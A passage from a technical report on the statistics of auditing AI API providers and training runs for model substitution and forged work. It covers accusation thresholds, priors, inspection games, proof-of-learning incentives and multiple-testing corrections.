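Under a fixed limit on the false accusation rate of, say, 5%, the verifier uses the point where the ROC curve crosses a vertical line at 5%. The expected-cost rule instead picks the point by the slope of the curve. If the verifier lowers the threshold slightly, so that the test also flags results with a likelihood ratio of r, power rises r times as much as the false accusation rate. The slope at any threshold is therefore the likelihood ratio at that threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the expected cost as long as the slope is above 990, so the best point is where the slope drops below 990.

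This limits the false accusation rate at the best point to at most 1/990, or about 0.1%, for any test. To the left of that point, the curve climbs at least 990 times as fast as it moves to the right, and power cannot exceed 1. Almost all of the area under the curve lies at higher false accusation rates and is irrelevant to this verifier. Even the region below 1% that Karvonen and colleagues score is about ten times too wide for these costs.

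A test with a smaller area can therefore be the better one. The count in the invented audit has an area of 0.993, but at the bar of 990 it catches only 54% of cheats. Suppose another test catches 60% of cheats through an error that an honest endpoint never makes, and does no better than chance on the remaining 40%. Its area is only 0.80, but it catches more cheats than the count and accuses nobody falsely.

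### The probability of guilt after a flag

For a given prior, the probability that a flagged party is guilty is

P(guilty | flag) = π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × false accusation rate)

*API-TAIL* reached a power of 0.69 against 10% substitution in long Qwen answers, with a design limit of 5% for false accusations. At these rates, if 1% of 10,000 providers cheat in this way, the test flags 69 of the 100 cheats and 495 of the 9,900 honest providers, so only 12% of the flagged providers are guilty. At a prior of 20%, it flags 1,380 cheats and 400 honest providers, so 78% of the flagged providers are guilty. The next table repeats the calculation for other priors and false accusation rates, assuming the power stays at 0.69, although in practice a stricter threshold would lose some power.

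| Prior | 5% false accusation rate | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 41% |
| 1% | 12% | 41% | 87% |
| 5% | 42% | 78% | 97% |
| 20% | 78% | 95% | 99% |
| 50% | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |

The expected-cost rule is equivalent to accusing when the probability of guilt exceeds C_F / (C_F + C_M). With a cost ratio of 10, this threshold is 10/11, or 91%. Even the 87% in the second row is below it, so a verifier with these costs would do better to accuse nobody than to accuse everyone the test flags.

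Collecting more data does little to strengthen an accusation if the verifier leaves the false accusation rate at 5%. When *API-TAIL* doubled its audit from 200 to 400 requests, power rose from 0.69 to 0.93, but with a 1% prior, that raises the probability that a flagged provider cheated only from 12% to 16%. Perfect power would raise it to 17%. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the power divided by the false accusation rate, so at a rate of 5% it can't exceed 20. An auditor with a larger budget should use it to make the threshold stricter.

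Reporting only that a count crossed the threshold also discards information about the strength of the evidence. In the invented audit, counts of six and ten both exceed the threshold set by the 5% limit, but at a prior of 1%, the probability of guilt is about 5% after a count of six and 97% after a count of ten.

### What each error costs

The cost ratio of 10 is an assumption, and the two kinds of error harm different people. Undetected model substitution harms the provider's customers. Cai and colleagues point out that it makes services built on the API unreliable, invalidates benchmarks that researchers run through it, and can change a model's safety or introduce biases. They give the example of a scientist who relies on a model's advertised abilities and unknowingly analyses data with a weaker one. These losses are spread over many customers, most of whom never find out, whereas a false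 accusation harms one company, whose customers may leave and not return after a retraction.

Some networks of independent GPU operators set a financial penalty for being flagged. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which operators deposit collateral when they join. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can confiscate the deposit if verifiers reject an operator's work. Operators who leave must wait for a fixed period before they get the deposit back, so that open cases can still lead to a penalty. A rejected operator can ask for a second check by newly drawn verifiers. Inexpensive and reliable appeals lower C_F, the cost of a false accusation. If they reduced the cost ratio from 10 to 1, the threshold at a 1% prior would fall from 990 to 99.

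Failing to detect tampering with training can be costly. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which ByteDance sought $1.1 million in damages from an intern it accused of attacking its language-model training.

Treaty disputes have been modelled the longest. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, considers an inspectorate that checks whether a state is keeping an arms-control agreement. The inspectorate loses e if it raises a false alarm, a if it detects a violation and c if it misses one, with e < a < c. Detecting a violation still counts as a loss because the treaty exists to prevent violations. The cost of a missed fraud, C_M, is therefore c − a, the extra loss from missing a violation, which can be small even when the violation is very harmful. With e = 1, c = 10 and a = 8, the cost ratio e/C_M is 0.5. If detection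 comes too late to undo much of the harm, so that a = 9.9, the ratio is 10.

The inspected state also loses f in a false alarm. A verifier who counts only its own loss, e, will set the threshold for accusation too low once both sides' losses are counted. So will an auditor who works for a customer and bears none of the provider's losses.

### Where a prior can come from

The priors of 1% and 20% used above are assumptions too. Published audits of API providers are the obvious place to look for better ones, but the share of endpoints that a survey flags is not the share that cheats. Some flags are false and some cheats pass:

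share flagged = π × power + (1 − π) × false accusation rate

so that

π = (share flagged − false accusation rate) / (power − false accusation rate)

Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints, or 35%. With their nominal false accusation rate of 5% and median power of 77%, the formula gives a prior of 42%. But hidden system prompts and other legitimate settings can push the real false accusation rate far above 5%. If the rate among honest commercial endpoints was 30%, the prior falls to 12%, and if it was 35%, the prior falls to about 1%. The same survey is therefore compatible with priors that differ by a factor of about 40, even before allowing for the small sample. The estimate also counts innocent mistakes as cheating.

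A survey's estimate of how common cheating is also depends on whom it audits. Studies of unofficial resellers, such as *Real Money, Fake Models*, look at a part of the market where fraud seems likely, so it would be unfair to apply their rates to a large cloud company. *API-TAIL* has the opposite bias. It excluded ten endpoints that used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. That was right for measuring false accusations, but the remaining endpoints can't show how common cheating is. Researchers may also be less inclined to publish a survey that found no cheating, and providers may change their behaviour once they know they are being tested.

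The parties will disagree about which group a provider belongs to. The provider will point to its own record and contracts, and a customer will point to the worst cases in the same marketplace. This disagreement matters less when the evidence is strong. In the invented audit, raising the prior from 1% to 50% lowers the required likelihood ratio from 990 to 10, but the threshold only drops from ten atypical answers to seven, because each one multiplies the likelihood ratio by five. If the only evidence is a flag with a likelihood ratio of 20, the probability of guilt is 17% with the 1% prior and 95% with the 50% prior.

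### Reporting the likelihood ratio

An auditor can avoid having to settle this disagreement by reporting the likelihood ratio, which each party can combine with its own prior:

odds of guilt after the test = odds of guilt before × LR

Suppose the auditor reports a likelihood ratio of 200. A provider who thinks that 0.5% of companies like itself cheat should put the probability of guilt at 50%. A regulator who starts from 5% gets 91%, and a customer who starts from 20% gets 98%. Anyone can see that they disagree because of their priors and not because of the measurements. They can also weigh the consequences of a mistake differently. A customer deciding whether to switch providers loses little by being wrong and can act on weak evidence, while a regulator considering a fine should require much stronger evidence.

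Unlike a p-value, a likelihood ratio requires a specific alternative. At a 5% false accusation rate, a flag from *API-TAIL* on long Qwen answers has a ratio of about 4 if the provider is suspected of sending 5% of requests to the previous release, 14 if the share is 10%, and 20 if it is 25%. For the same release on the developer's own platform, the test had zero power when the share was 5% or 10%, so a flag is evidence against those explanations. The auditor should list the ratio for each kind of tampering it considers plausible. For the honest hypothesis, it should use the legitimate configuration under which the result is most probable, so that the ratio doesn't exaggerate the evidence.

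The number of honest runs limits the likelihood ratio that the auditor can support. After 300 honest runs without a flag, the false accusation rate could still be as high as 1%, so a flag from a test with a power of 0.69 supports a ratio of at most about 69. Supporting a ratio of 690 takes about 3,000 honest runs without a flag, and 690 is still below the bar of 990.

### The prior responds to the test

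So far, we have treated the prior as fixed, like the prevalence of a disease, but it can depend on the test because a rational provider takes the test into account when deciding whether to cheat. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a branch of game theory that deals with this problem. An inspection game extends a statistical test to the case where the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide a violation. Researchers developed these games for arms control in the 1960s, and later applied them to accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

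Avenhaus starts with ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. A ride costs f, a passenger without a ticket pays a fine b, and checking one passenger costs the operator e. If inspectors check a share p of passengers, a fare dodger expects to pay p × b. Dodging stops being attractive when this equals the fare, so p = f/b. The operator gains from checking as long as the expected fine exceeds the cost of the check, so the share of dodgers settles at e/b. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check, the operator checks 5% of passengers and 2.5% of them dodge the fare.

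At this point neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. The share of dodgers, which is the auditor's prior, depends on the cost of a check and the size of the fine. The ticket price affects only how often inspectors check. Avenhaus reports that the real figures in Munich roughly fit the predicted checking rate. However, the fines covered only about half of the inspectors' cost, while the model predicts that they cover all of it. He suggests this is because regular fare dodgers learn to recognize the inspectors.

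Ticket inspectors make few mistakes. Avenhaus's arms-control game adds false alarms, with the inspectorate's losses e, a and c from above. The inspectorate either verifies or does nothing, and the state either complies or violates the treaty. If false alarms are impossible and detection is likely enough, the state complies. With false alarms, full compliance can't last. If every state complied, verifying would produce nothing but false alarms, the inspectorate would stop, and violating would pay. Where the test is good enough to make violations unprofitable whenever it is used, both sides settle into mixed behaviour, and the odds of a violation are

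odds of cheating = (e / (c − a)) × (false accusation rate / power)

The first fraction is the cost ratio from the expected-cost rule. With a cost ratio of 10 and a power of 0.69, a test with a 5% false accusation rate leads to cheating in 42% of cases, compared with 13% at a 1% rate and 1.4% at a 0.1% rate. A better test lowers the prior probability of cheating because it makes verification more worthwhile.

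Multiplying the formula's odds of cheating by the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is power divided by the false accusation rate, always gives the cost ratio. The probability of guilt after a flag is therefore 91% with all three tests. A better test reduces cheating but doesn't change this probability, because there are fewer cheats left to catch. Real providers don't calculate this precisely, and some would never cheat whatever the incentive, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the effect. A verifier who introduces a stricter or more powerful test shouldn't keep using the prior from before the change.

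### How often to check in order to deter

The inspectorate can do better by committing to a procedure in advance. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies inspectors who announce their test before the inspected party decides what to do. The best announced test has the false alarm rate at which the inspected party is indifferent between complying and violating, and in equilibrium it complies. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) finds the same effect for the timing of inspections. If the inspector commits to a randomized schedule, the inspected party complies as long as inspections remain, whereas it would sometimes violate the rules without that commitment.

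The same reasoning shows how often a verifier has to audit. Suppose cheating brings a provider a gain G, and a flagged provider loses this gain and pays a penalty P. The verifier audits with probability q. A cheat expects

G − q × power × (G + P)

An honest provider gains nothing from cheating but sometimes pays the penalty by mistake, so it expects −q × false accusation rate × P. Honesty is the better choice if

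q × [power × (G + P) − false accusation rate × P] > G

With a gain of 1, a penalty of 9, a power of 0.69 and a false accusation rate of 1%, the bracket is 6.9 − 0.09 = 6.81, so the audit probability q must exceed 1/6.81, or about one provider in seven. Raising the false accusation rate to 5% would increase the required q only from 0.15 to 0.16, while halving the power would roughly double it. Power therefore has the most effect on deterrence, while the probability that a flagged provider is guilty depends mainly on the false accusation rate.

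Successful deterrence therefore creates a fairness problem. If nobody cheats, the prior is zero and every flagged provider is innocent, but the verifier must keep penalizing them or the threat loses its credibility. With the numbers above, an honest provider's expected loss is 0.15 × 0.01 × 9, or about 0.013, a little over 1% of what it could have gained by cheating. That loss is small on average, but it falls entirely on the few honest providers who are wrongly flagged. Raising the penalty to 99 cuts the required audit rate to about 1.5% and leaves the expected loss nearly the same, but concentrates it on about one honest provider in 7,000, who loses 99.

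The condition must also hold for each kind of cheating a provider might choose. If the gain is proportional to the share of substituted requests, a provider who substitutes 5% instead of 10% gains 0.5. But *API-TAIL*'s power falls from 0.69 to 0.19, so the required audit rate rises to 0.29. A verifier who sets the audit rate q for the 10% case would leave 5% substitution profitable.

Even auditing everyone (q = 1) may not deter this fraud. The penalty must still exceed G × (1 − power) / (power − false accusation rate), which is 0.46 times the gain for a power of 0.69 and a false accusation rate of 1%. If the verifier can't collect that much, for instance because the provider has no deposit and can reopen under another name, testing alone can't deter the fraud.

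### Proof-of-learning that makes cheating unprofitable

Zhao and colleagues apply this approach to training. They aim for a property they call incentive security, which means that a trainer who wants to make money should never be better off cheating. This is a weaker goal than catching every forged training log. They divide the training run into T stages, and after each stage the trainer publishes a hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. The verifier waits until all the hashes are public, then picks n stages at random and repeats them.

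Suppose the verifier checks a single stage, recognizes dishonest work whenever it sees it, and takes no penalty beyond refusing the reward R. Honest training costs M. A trainer who does a share ρ of the stages honestly spends ρM and passes with probability ρ, so its expected profit is

ρR − ρM = ρ(R − M)

If the reward exceeds the cost of the work, the trainer's expected profit grows with ρ, the share of the work done, so doing all of it is the most profitable choice. A trainer who skips one stage in 1,000 saves a thousandth of the cost but loses, on average, a thousandth of the larger reward. The rule works because the chance of being caught rises in proportion to the amount of fraud.

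Competition complicates the calculation, because a trainer who skips work finishes sooner and may win a race for the reward. Verifiers may also fail to recognize a dishonest stage. Zhao and colleagues write β for M/R, κ for the probability that checking a dishonest stage exposes it, and λ for a limit on how quickly the chance of winning falls as the trainer takes longer. Without a penalty, the following number of checks is sufficient, as long as the reward is somewhat higher than the cost:

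n ≥ max{ 2(λ + β)/(βκ), (2/κ) × ln(T/β) }

With a penalty of γ times the reward, it is enough that

n > max{ β/(γκ), λ/κ }

For 1,000 stages, a reward of twice the cost, κ = 1/2 and no competition, the first formula gives 31 stages to check. If the trainer also forfeits a deposit equal to the reward, the second gives two. Very large penalties would reduce the number of checks further, but they would require equally large deposits, which few trainers could afford.

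Zhao and colleagues trained small image classifiers for 1,000 stages, with five verifiers, no penalty and a reward of twice the computing cost. Without competition, honest training was the most profitable choice even when each verifier checked only one stage. With ten or more stages checked, a trainer lost money unless it did at least 90% of the work honestly. Checking 50 stages took each verifier 6.1% of the time needed for training.

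These guarantees assume that honest work always passes, so the false accusation rate is zero. The protocol prescribes the random seeds and requires the weights from repeated training to match the trainer's exactly. Zhao and colleagues suggest high-precision arithmetic and a very small tolerance for machines that round differently, but they don't measure how often an honest trainer on another type of GPU would then fail. An honest trainer who failed would lose the whole reward, and each additional stage the verifier checks adds another chance of failing.

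Deterrence also weakens the verifier's motivation. If no trainer cheats, a verifier who reports a pass without checking is always right and saves the cost of checking. This problem, known as the verifier's dilemma, also prevents full compliance in Avenhaus's game. Zhao and colleagues prove that if checking costs anything and verifiers report only a pass or a fail, no payment scheme has an equilibrium in which trainer and verifier are both certain to be honest. In their solution, the trainer runs a secret selection of stages with one of two alternative seeds, which doesn't harm the model. Verifiers earn a reward for each of these stages they identify and pay a penalty for a wrong report. In the experiments, 20% of stages are chosen this way, so a verifier has a 20% chance per stage of finding something even when there is no fraud. At that rate, the reward has to be more than 11 times the cost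 of repeating a stage.

A trainer who wants to corrupt the model may not care about the reward. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that other safeguards are needed against a trainer with an outside interest in a wrong result, and propose adding methods that look for anomalies in the training. If a corrupted model is worth 100 to the trainer and the penalty remains 9, the deterrence condition requires an audit probability of 1.33 at a power of 0.69, so even checking every run would not deter the attack.

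## How can thousands of layers and checkpoints be checked without flagging honest parties?

The false accusation rates calculated so far apply to a single comparison. A verifier who replays part of a training run may compare thousands of layers at hundreds of checkpoints, and each comparison is another chance for noise in an honest run to cross the threshold. Suppose the verifier makes 10,000 independent checks, each with a false flag rate of 0.1%, and rejects the run if any check fails. An honest run passes every check with probability 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%, so the verifier flags about 99.995% of honest runs.

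The average number of false flags is the number of checks times the false-flag rate of each check, which here is ten. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which 60 tests at the 5% level produce about three false findings.

To keep the false-alarm rate for a run of 10,000 checks at 1%, the verifier must cut the rate for each check to about one in a million. If the scores follow a bell curve, this raises the cutoff from 2.33 standard deviations for a single check to 4.75. Suppose tampering raises one layer's score by four standard deviations. The verifier would catch it 95% of the time with the single-check cutoff, but only 23% of the time with the stricter one. Getting back to 95% takes about 2.6 times as many independent measurements per layer. Adding more checks after that raises the cutoff only slightly, to 5.61 for a million checks.

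Such a strict cutoff is harder to calibrate because, under the 3/n bound, the verifier must either run millions of checks on honest parties or extrapolate the tail of the distribution.

### Four standard corrections

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false flag among all the checks. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below α by flagging a check only if its p-value is at most α/m, where m is the number of checks. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, and m × α/m = α. The bound holds however the checks are related.

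Šidák's version replaces α/m with

1 − (1 − α)^(1/m)

Šidák's formula gives the exact limit for each check when the checks are independent, and this limit is slightly higher than Bonferroni's. For 10,000 checks and α = 1%, it is 1.005 in a million instead of one in a million. Khosla used the formula to turn a rate per matrix product into a rate for each of its 4,096 rows, and the Bonferroni correction would have given practically the same threshold.

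Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. It also controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence among the p-values, and it never flags fewer checks than Bonferroni.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls a different quantity, the false discovery rate. This is the expected share of false flags among all the flags, counted as zero when there are none. The verifier picks a tolerated share q, finds the largest k for which

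p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × q/m

and flags the k checks with the smallest p-values. The limit loosens as more checks look suspicious, because a long list can contain a few mistakes and still have a small share of them.

This example has ten layers, with α and q both at 5%. The table lists the six smallest p-values, and the other four are above 0.1.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
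|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.0054 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.0120 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| 4 | 0.0175 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| 6 | 0.0410 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 |

Bonferroni flags one layer, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg five. Without correction, the verifier would flag all six. A verifier can also publish an adjusted p-value for each layer, so readers can apply their own q. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives this value as the smallest p₍ⱼ₎ × m/j over all ranks j from the layer's own rank upwards. The fifth layer's adjusted value is 0.0240 × 10/5 = 0.048.

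The right correction depends on what the verifier wants to know. A verifier asking whether a run departed from the stated work anywhere should control the family-wise error rate, because a single false flag is enough to accuse an honest trainer. Holm's method has no advantage over Bonferroni's here, since neither flags anything unless the smallest p-value is at most α/m. A verifier deciding which layers an engineer should inspect should control the false discovery rate, because a false flag wastes an hour of work. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes the same choice in selecting safe settings for a deployed model, where one can limit either the probability of including any unsafe setting or the expected share of unsafe settings among those selected.

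*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compared the Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections in an audit that searches language model answers for unusual treatment of combinations of personal attributes. The test data contained planted effects, so the correct flags were known. Holm gave almost the same flags as Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much smaller share of its flags were correct.

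### Layers that shift together

A new GPU driver, the software that operates the chip, can change the rounding in every layer at once. The Bonferroni guarantee still holds, but the correction is stricter than necessary. If all 10,000 layers always changed together, the verifier would in effect be making one check, and a cutoff of 2.33 would be enough.

The table covers the cases in between. It assumes each layer's score is the sum of a shift shared by all layers and the layer's own noise, weighted so that any two layers have the correlation in the first column. The Bonferroni cutoff is 4.75 in every row. The last column gives the chance of catching the tampered layer when tampering raises its score by four standard deviations.

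| Correlation between layers | Cutoff for a 1% false accusation rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4.44 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 3.44 | 71% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 95% |

A moderate correlation gains little, and only a very strong one makes Bonferroni a poor choice on grounds of power.

A verifier rarely knows the correlations between layers, but doesn't need to estimate them if it calibrates the maximum over all layers on whole honest runs. The verifier repeats the honest computation many times, divides each layer's difference by the typical honest difference for that layer, and keeps the largest value from each run. The threshold is a high percentile of these maxima. If a driver change moves many layers together, it does so in the honest runs too, so the maxima include its effect.

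The main advantage of calibrating the maximum across layers is that it needs fewer honest runs than Bonferroni. If a verifier does 99 honest runs and sets the threshold at the highest maximum among them, the next honest run has a 1% chance of exceeding it, however many layers there are. Bonferroni would need a reliable one-in-a-million percentile for every layer. Calibrating the maximum is therefore better when a verifier can complete about a hundred honest runs, as with short training segments or batches of model answers. Bonferroni with a fitted tail is more practical when honest runs take too much compute to repeat, or when the layers are close to independent.

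Dividing by the typical honest difference is necessary because some layers are noisier than others. Without it, the noisiest layer supplies nearly every maximum, and tampering in a quiet layer would have to exceed the noisy layer's rounding errors to be noticed. The verifier should estimate the scales from one group of honest runs and take the maxima that set the threshold from another. In a sample of ten values, no value can lie more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from the sample mean, so a threshold based on ten runs standardized with their own mean and spread would never exceed 2.85. In a fresh honest run with 10,000 independent layers, more than 100 layers would exceed that threshold.

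As with any threshold, the honest runs for both methods have to cover the accused party's hardware and driver.

Khosla's hardware check already uses a maximum, comparing the largest of the 4,096 row differences with one threshold. The rows were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.000126, so calibrating on whole products would have gained no power. It would have removed the independence assumption, but left only 20,000 maxima, instead of 80 million rows, for fitting the tail. Khosla's earlier design avoided multiplicity by adding all the rows into a single number, which can average away errors that row-by-row checks with a correction can find. It detected none of 1,800 injected errors, which were changed signs and small changes in the digits. The row-by-row check caught 155 of 200 single sign changes.

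Khosla also found a programming error that could affect any rule of this kind. When a corrupted product gave a difference that was infinite or not a number, the analysis code's comparison with the threshold came out false, so the worst failures passed. This error understated detection by up to 14 percentage points in some settings. A verifier should flag any value that isn't finite.

### The largest error in proof-of-learning

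Proof-of-learning also uses a maximum over time, since the tolerance δ of Jia and colleagues must exceed the largest replay error at any step. The guarantee therefore holds whichever segments the verifier later replays, including those with the largest weight changes, whose errors may not be typical.

The largest error in one honest run is a weak threshold, though, because a second honest run of the same length exceeds it about half the time. Jia and colleagues can set δ well above the honest errors, since the errors of short replays are tiny compared with the distance between unrelated models. A verifier who wants to detect small changes has to set δ much closer to the honest errors, and then the chance of flagging an honest run depends on the number of segments.

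Jia and colleagues express the probability that a log passes as a product with one factor for each replayed segment. Their experiments ran for 200 epochs. If the verifier replays five segments per epoch and an honest segment fails 0.1% of the time, an honest trainer passes with probability 0.999^1,000, or 37%. Many models also start from the weights of an earlier model, which needs its own log, and the pass probabilities multiply along this chain. If each of five logs passes 99% of the time, all five pass only 95% of the time.

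If a trainer claims to have started from random weights, the verifier also applies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each layer to see whether its initial weights follow the claimed distribution. The verifier rejects the log if any layer's p-value is below the significance level. Jia and colleagues write that this level needs a correction, such as Bonferroni's, if the layers are not initialized independently, but independent layers need one too. At their level of 1%, an honest trainer's network fails 18% of the time if it has 20 independently initialized layers and 39% of the time if it has 50.

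Correcting the significance level for multiple tests would have sacrificed almost no power. The smallest p-value fell to nearly zero within a few training steps. On average, it fell below 1% after seven steps in the smaller network and one step in the larger, while both models were still classifying images at about chance level. When tampering leaves such strong traces, a verifier can use a very strict threshold without losing power.

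Nguyen and colleagues use a count instead of the maximum in the statistical part of their test. The verifier gives each training step an anomaly score and accepts the run if the fraction of steps above a cutoff is small enough. If an honest run has 10,000 independent steps and each has a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged, the run has ten flagged steps on average and more than 18 only 0.7% of the time. The verifier can keep the loose cutoff for each step and still rarely reject an honest run.

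A count is good at finding mild changes in many steps, but tampering with only five steps would be hard to tell from the noise in an honest run. A count also depends heavily on the steps being independent, so one driver fault lasting 200 steps would make an honest trainer fail. Replaying segments, the other part of the test, can expose a change too short to affect the count if the verifier happens to pick a segment that contains it.

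### Many providers, months and metrics

An auditor who tests 100 honest providers every month at a 5% false accusation rate runs 1,200 tests a year and should expect about 60 false flags. If the monthly tests are independent, each honest provider has a 46% chance of at least one flag within the year.

The same honest providers would tend to be flagged repeatedly, because false accusation rates vary between services and legitimate but unusual settings produce similar results every month. The average rate determines the expected total, but most of the 60 flags could fall on a handful of companies. An outsider might take the repeated flags as confirmation of tampering, although they only show that the unusual behavior persists.

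The auditor has to decide which tests belong to one family, meaning the group of tests that shares one limit on the chance of a false accusation. If the family is a single provider's 12 monthly audits and the limit is 1% a year, the level for each audit is 0.083%. This gives every provider the same protection. If the family is all 1,200 audits of 100 providers, the level falls to about 0.0008%, and the evidence needed against one company depends on how many others the auditor happened to test. With a separate family for each of the 100 providers, the auditor expects one false accusation a year, so readers of the published list should expect it to contain one innocent company.

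Using several metrics multiplies the number of checks again. A verifier might compare tokens, activations and timing, and flag a run if any of them looks wrong. If each of five metrics has a 1% false positive rate, the combined false accusation rate can be as high as 5%. With five metrics, 10,000 layers and 12 audits a year, there are 600,000 checks, and the Bonferroni cutoff for a yearly false accusation rate of 1% is 5.52 standard deviations. If the metrics respond to the same rounding noise, the verifier can avoid much of this increase in the cutoff by putting them on a common scale and calibrating one cutoff for the largest value across all metrics and layers.

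### Rules chosen after seeing the results

An auditor who chooses a test after looking at the data has made more comparisons than will appear in the report. If someone tries 20 independent combinations of metric and prompt set on an honest provider, each at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will flag the provider. Reporting the exact p-value of the chosen test doesn't fix this, because that p-value doesn't account for the other tests.

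The auditor can prevent this by fixing the method in advance. Khosla set the rules for the tail fit beforehand and registered a target of catching 90% of single changes in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its size. The check caught 304 of 400, or 76%, so Khosla reported a failure. Someone who chose the target afterwards could have called 76% a success. If an auditor needs to tune a rule, the final test should run on data that wasn't used for tuning.

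Some tests are designed to search, and the auditor then has to account for the number of possibilities searched. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a detector that looks for a watermark anywhere within a longer document by examining many windows and keeping the best match. The detector multiplies the p-value by the number of ways the windows could have been chosen. When it looks for two separate windows among 1,000, there are 499,500 possible pairs, so it multiplies the p-value by 499,500, and then by two because it also considered a single window. A raw p-value of one in 100 million becomes about 1%.

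A verifier looking for the most suspicious stretch of a training log faces the same problem. A log of 10,000 steps contains about 50 million continuous stretches, so splitting a family-wise rate of 1% equally among them allows each a false-positive rate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is far too strict, because two stretches that differ by one step have nearly identical scores. The verifier would do better to run the whole search on complete honest logs and set its threshold from the most suspicious score in each.

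### Testing many streams as the data arrive

A rule that looks only at the largest score can miss evidence spread thinly across many scores. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) raise this objection to Bonferroni in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, which tests whether a model was trained on a given collection of documents. Suppose tampering raises 2,000 of 10,000 layer scores by one standard deviation. Bonferroni at the 1% level detects this only 17% of the time. If the layers are independent, the sum of all the scores rises by 20 of its own standard deviations, which is easy to detect. But a correlation of just 0.01 between the layers makes the sum's standard deviation ten times as large, so the rise is only two standard deviations.

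Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, study how to combine evidence from k streams of data while it is still coming in. Each observation Z lies between −1 and 1 and averages zero if the system works as intended on that stream. The global null hypothesis is that all k averages are zero. For each stream, the auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets a fraction λ on the next observation:

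new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λZ)

If the average is zero, the wealth does not grow on average, however λ is chosen in advance, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The auditor can therefore check the wealth after every observation and stop at any time. This wealth is an example of an e-process.

Bharti and colleagues study four ways of combining the streams and prove an upper bound on how long each takes to detect a departure. The table gives the leading terms of these bounds for large k and small α, omitting constants and the size of the departure.

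| Rule | Raises the alarm when | One stream departs | All streams depart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | largest wealth ≥ k/α | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) + ln k |
| Average | average wealth ≥ 1/α | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) |
| Product | product of all wealths ≥ 1/α | ln(1/α) + k ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |
| Balanced | half the average plus half the product ≥ 1/α | ln(1/α) + ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |

The average rule is never slower than Bonferroni on the same data, since an average of k positive numbers is at least the largest divided by k. The product grows quickly if many streams provide evidence, but when only one does, random losses on the others reduce it. The balanced rule comes close to the speed of the average or the product, whichever is faster.

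These bounds are useful for ranking the rules but predict the waiting time poorly. The full bound for the product has another term, which does not depend on α or k when all streams depart. For a departure of 0.1 in each of 250 streams and α = 1%, the term in the table is about 2 and the other term is about 460, before constants.

The simulations used 250 streams, departures of 0.1 and α = 1%, with 1,000 repetitions. When only a few streams departed, Bonferroni and the average raised alarms fastest, and the balanced rule was almost as fast. The product had not raised an alarm after 1,000 observations per stream. With 30% of streams departing, all four took about 140 to 200 observations. With 75%, the product and balanced rules needed fewer than 50, and the other two took longer. Bharti and colleagues found the same pattern with a medical image classifier on ten types of image. The product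 and balanced rules were fastest when the classifier was biased on eight types, while Bonferroni and the average were fastest when it was biased on one.

When verifying a training run, the product can flag an honest trainer, because its proof multiplies expected values across streams, which requires independence. Suppose the 250 streams are layers that move in perfect step. Their wealths are identical, so the product is one wealth raised to the power of 250. Honest noise can easily raise that wealth by 2%, and 1.02^250 is about 141, which crosses the alarm level of 100. The balanced rule contains the product, so it fails too. The average remains valid when streams move together, so it is safer for layers. The product is better suited to streams with separate sources of noise, such as unrelated machines.

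The null hypothesis also requires averages of exactly zero, so an auditor who never stops testing will eventually flag an honest party for a difference caused by its GPU, unless the test allows for such differences. An alarm doesn't show which stream caused it. If each stream comes from a different provider, an alarm means that at least one provider departed from the stated service, but it isn't enough to accuse any particular one.

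### Why false-discovery control can fail one accused party

Benjamini-Hochberg does name individuals, but the evidence it requires against each one depends on the others. Suppose an auditor tests 100 providers with q = 5%, and one of them has a p-value of 0.03. If no other provider looks suspicious, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.0005, so this provider isn't flagged. If 60 others have p-values near zero, this provider ranks 61st, the limit rises to 61 × 0.05/100 = 0.0305, and it is flagged on the same evidence.

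The guarantee for the list as a whole still holds. If those 60 providers are the only cheats, the auditor expects 1.2 of the 40 honest ones to have p-values below 0.03, about 2% of the list. But the provider with a p-value of 0.03 is almost certainly innocent, because its result is very different from those of the 60 cheats and close to what an unlucky honest company would get. An auditor could accidentally create this problem by including 60 notorious resellers in a survey of reputable companies.

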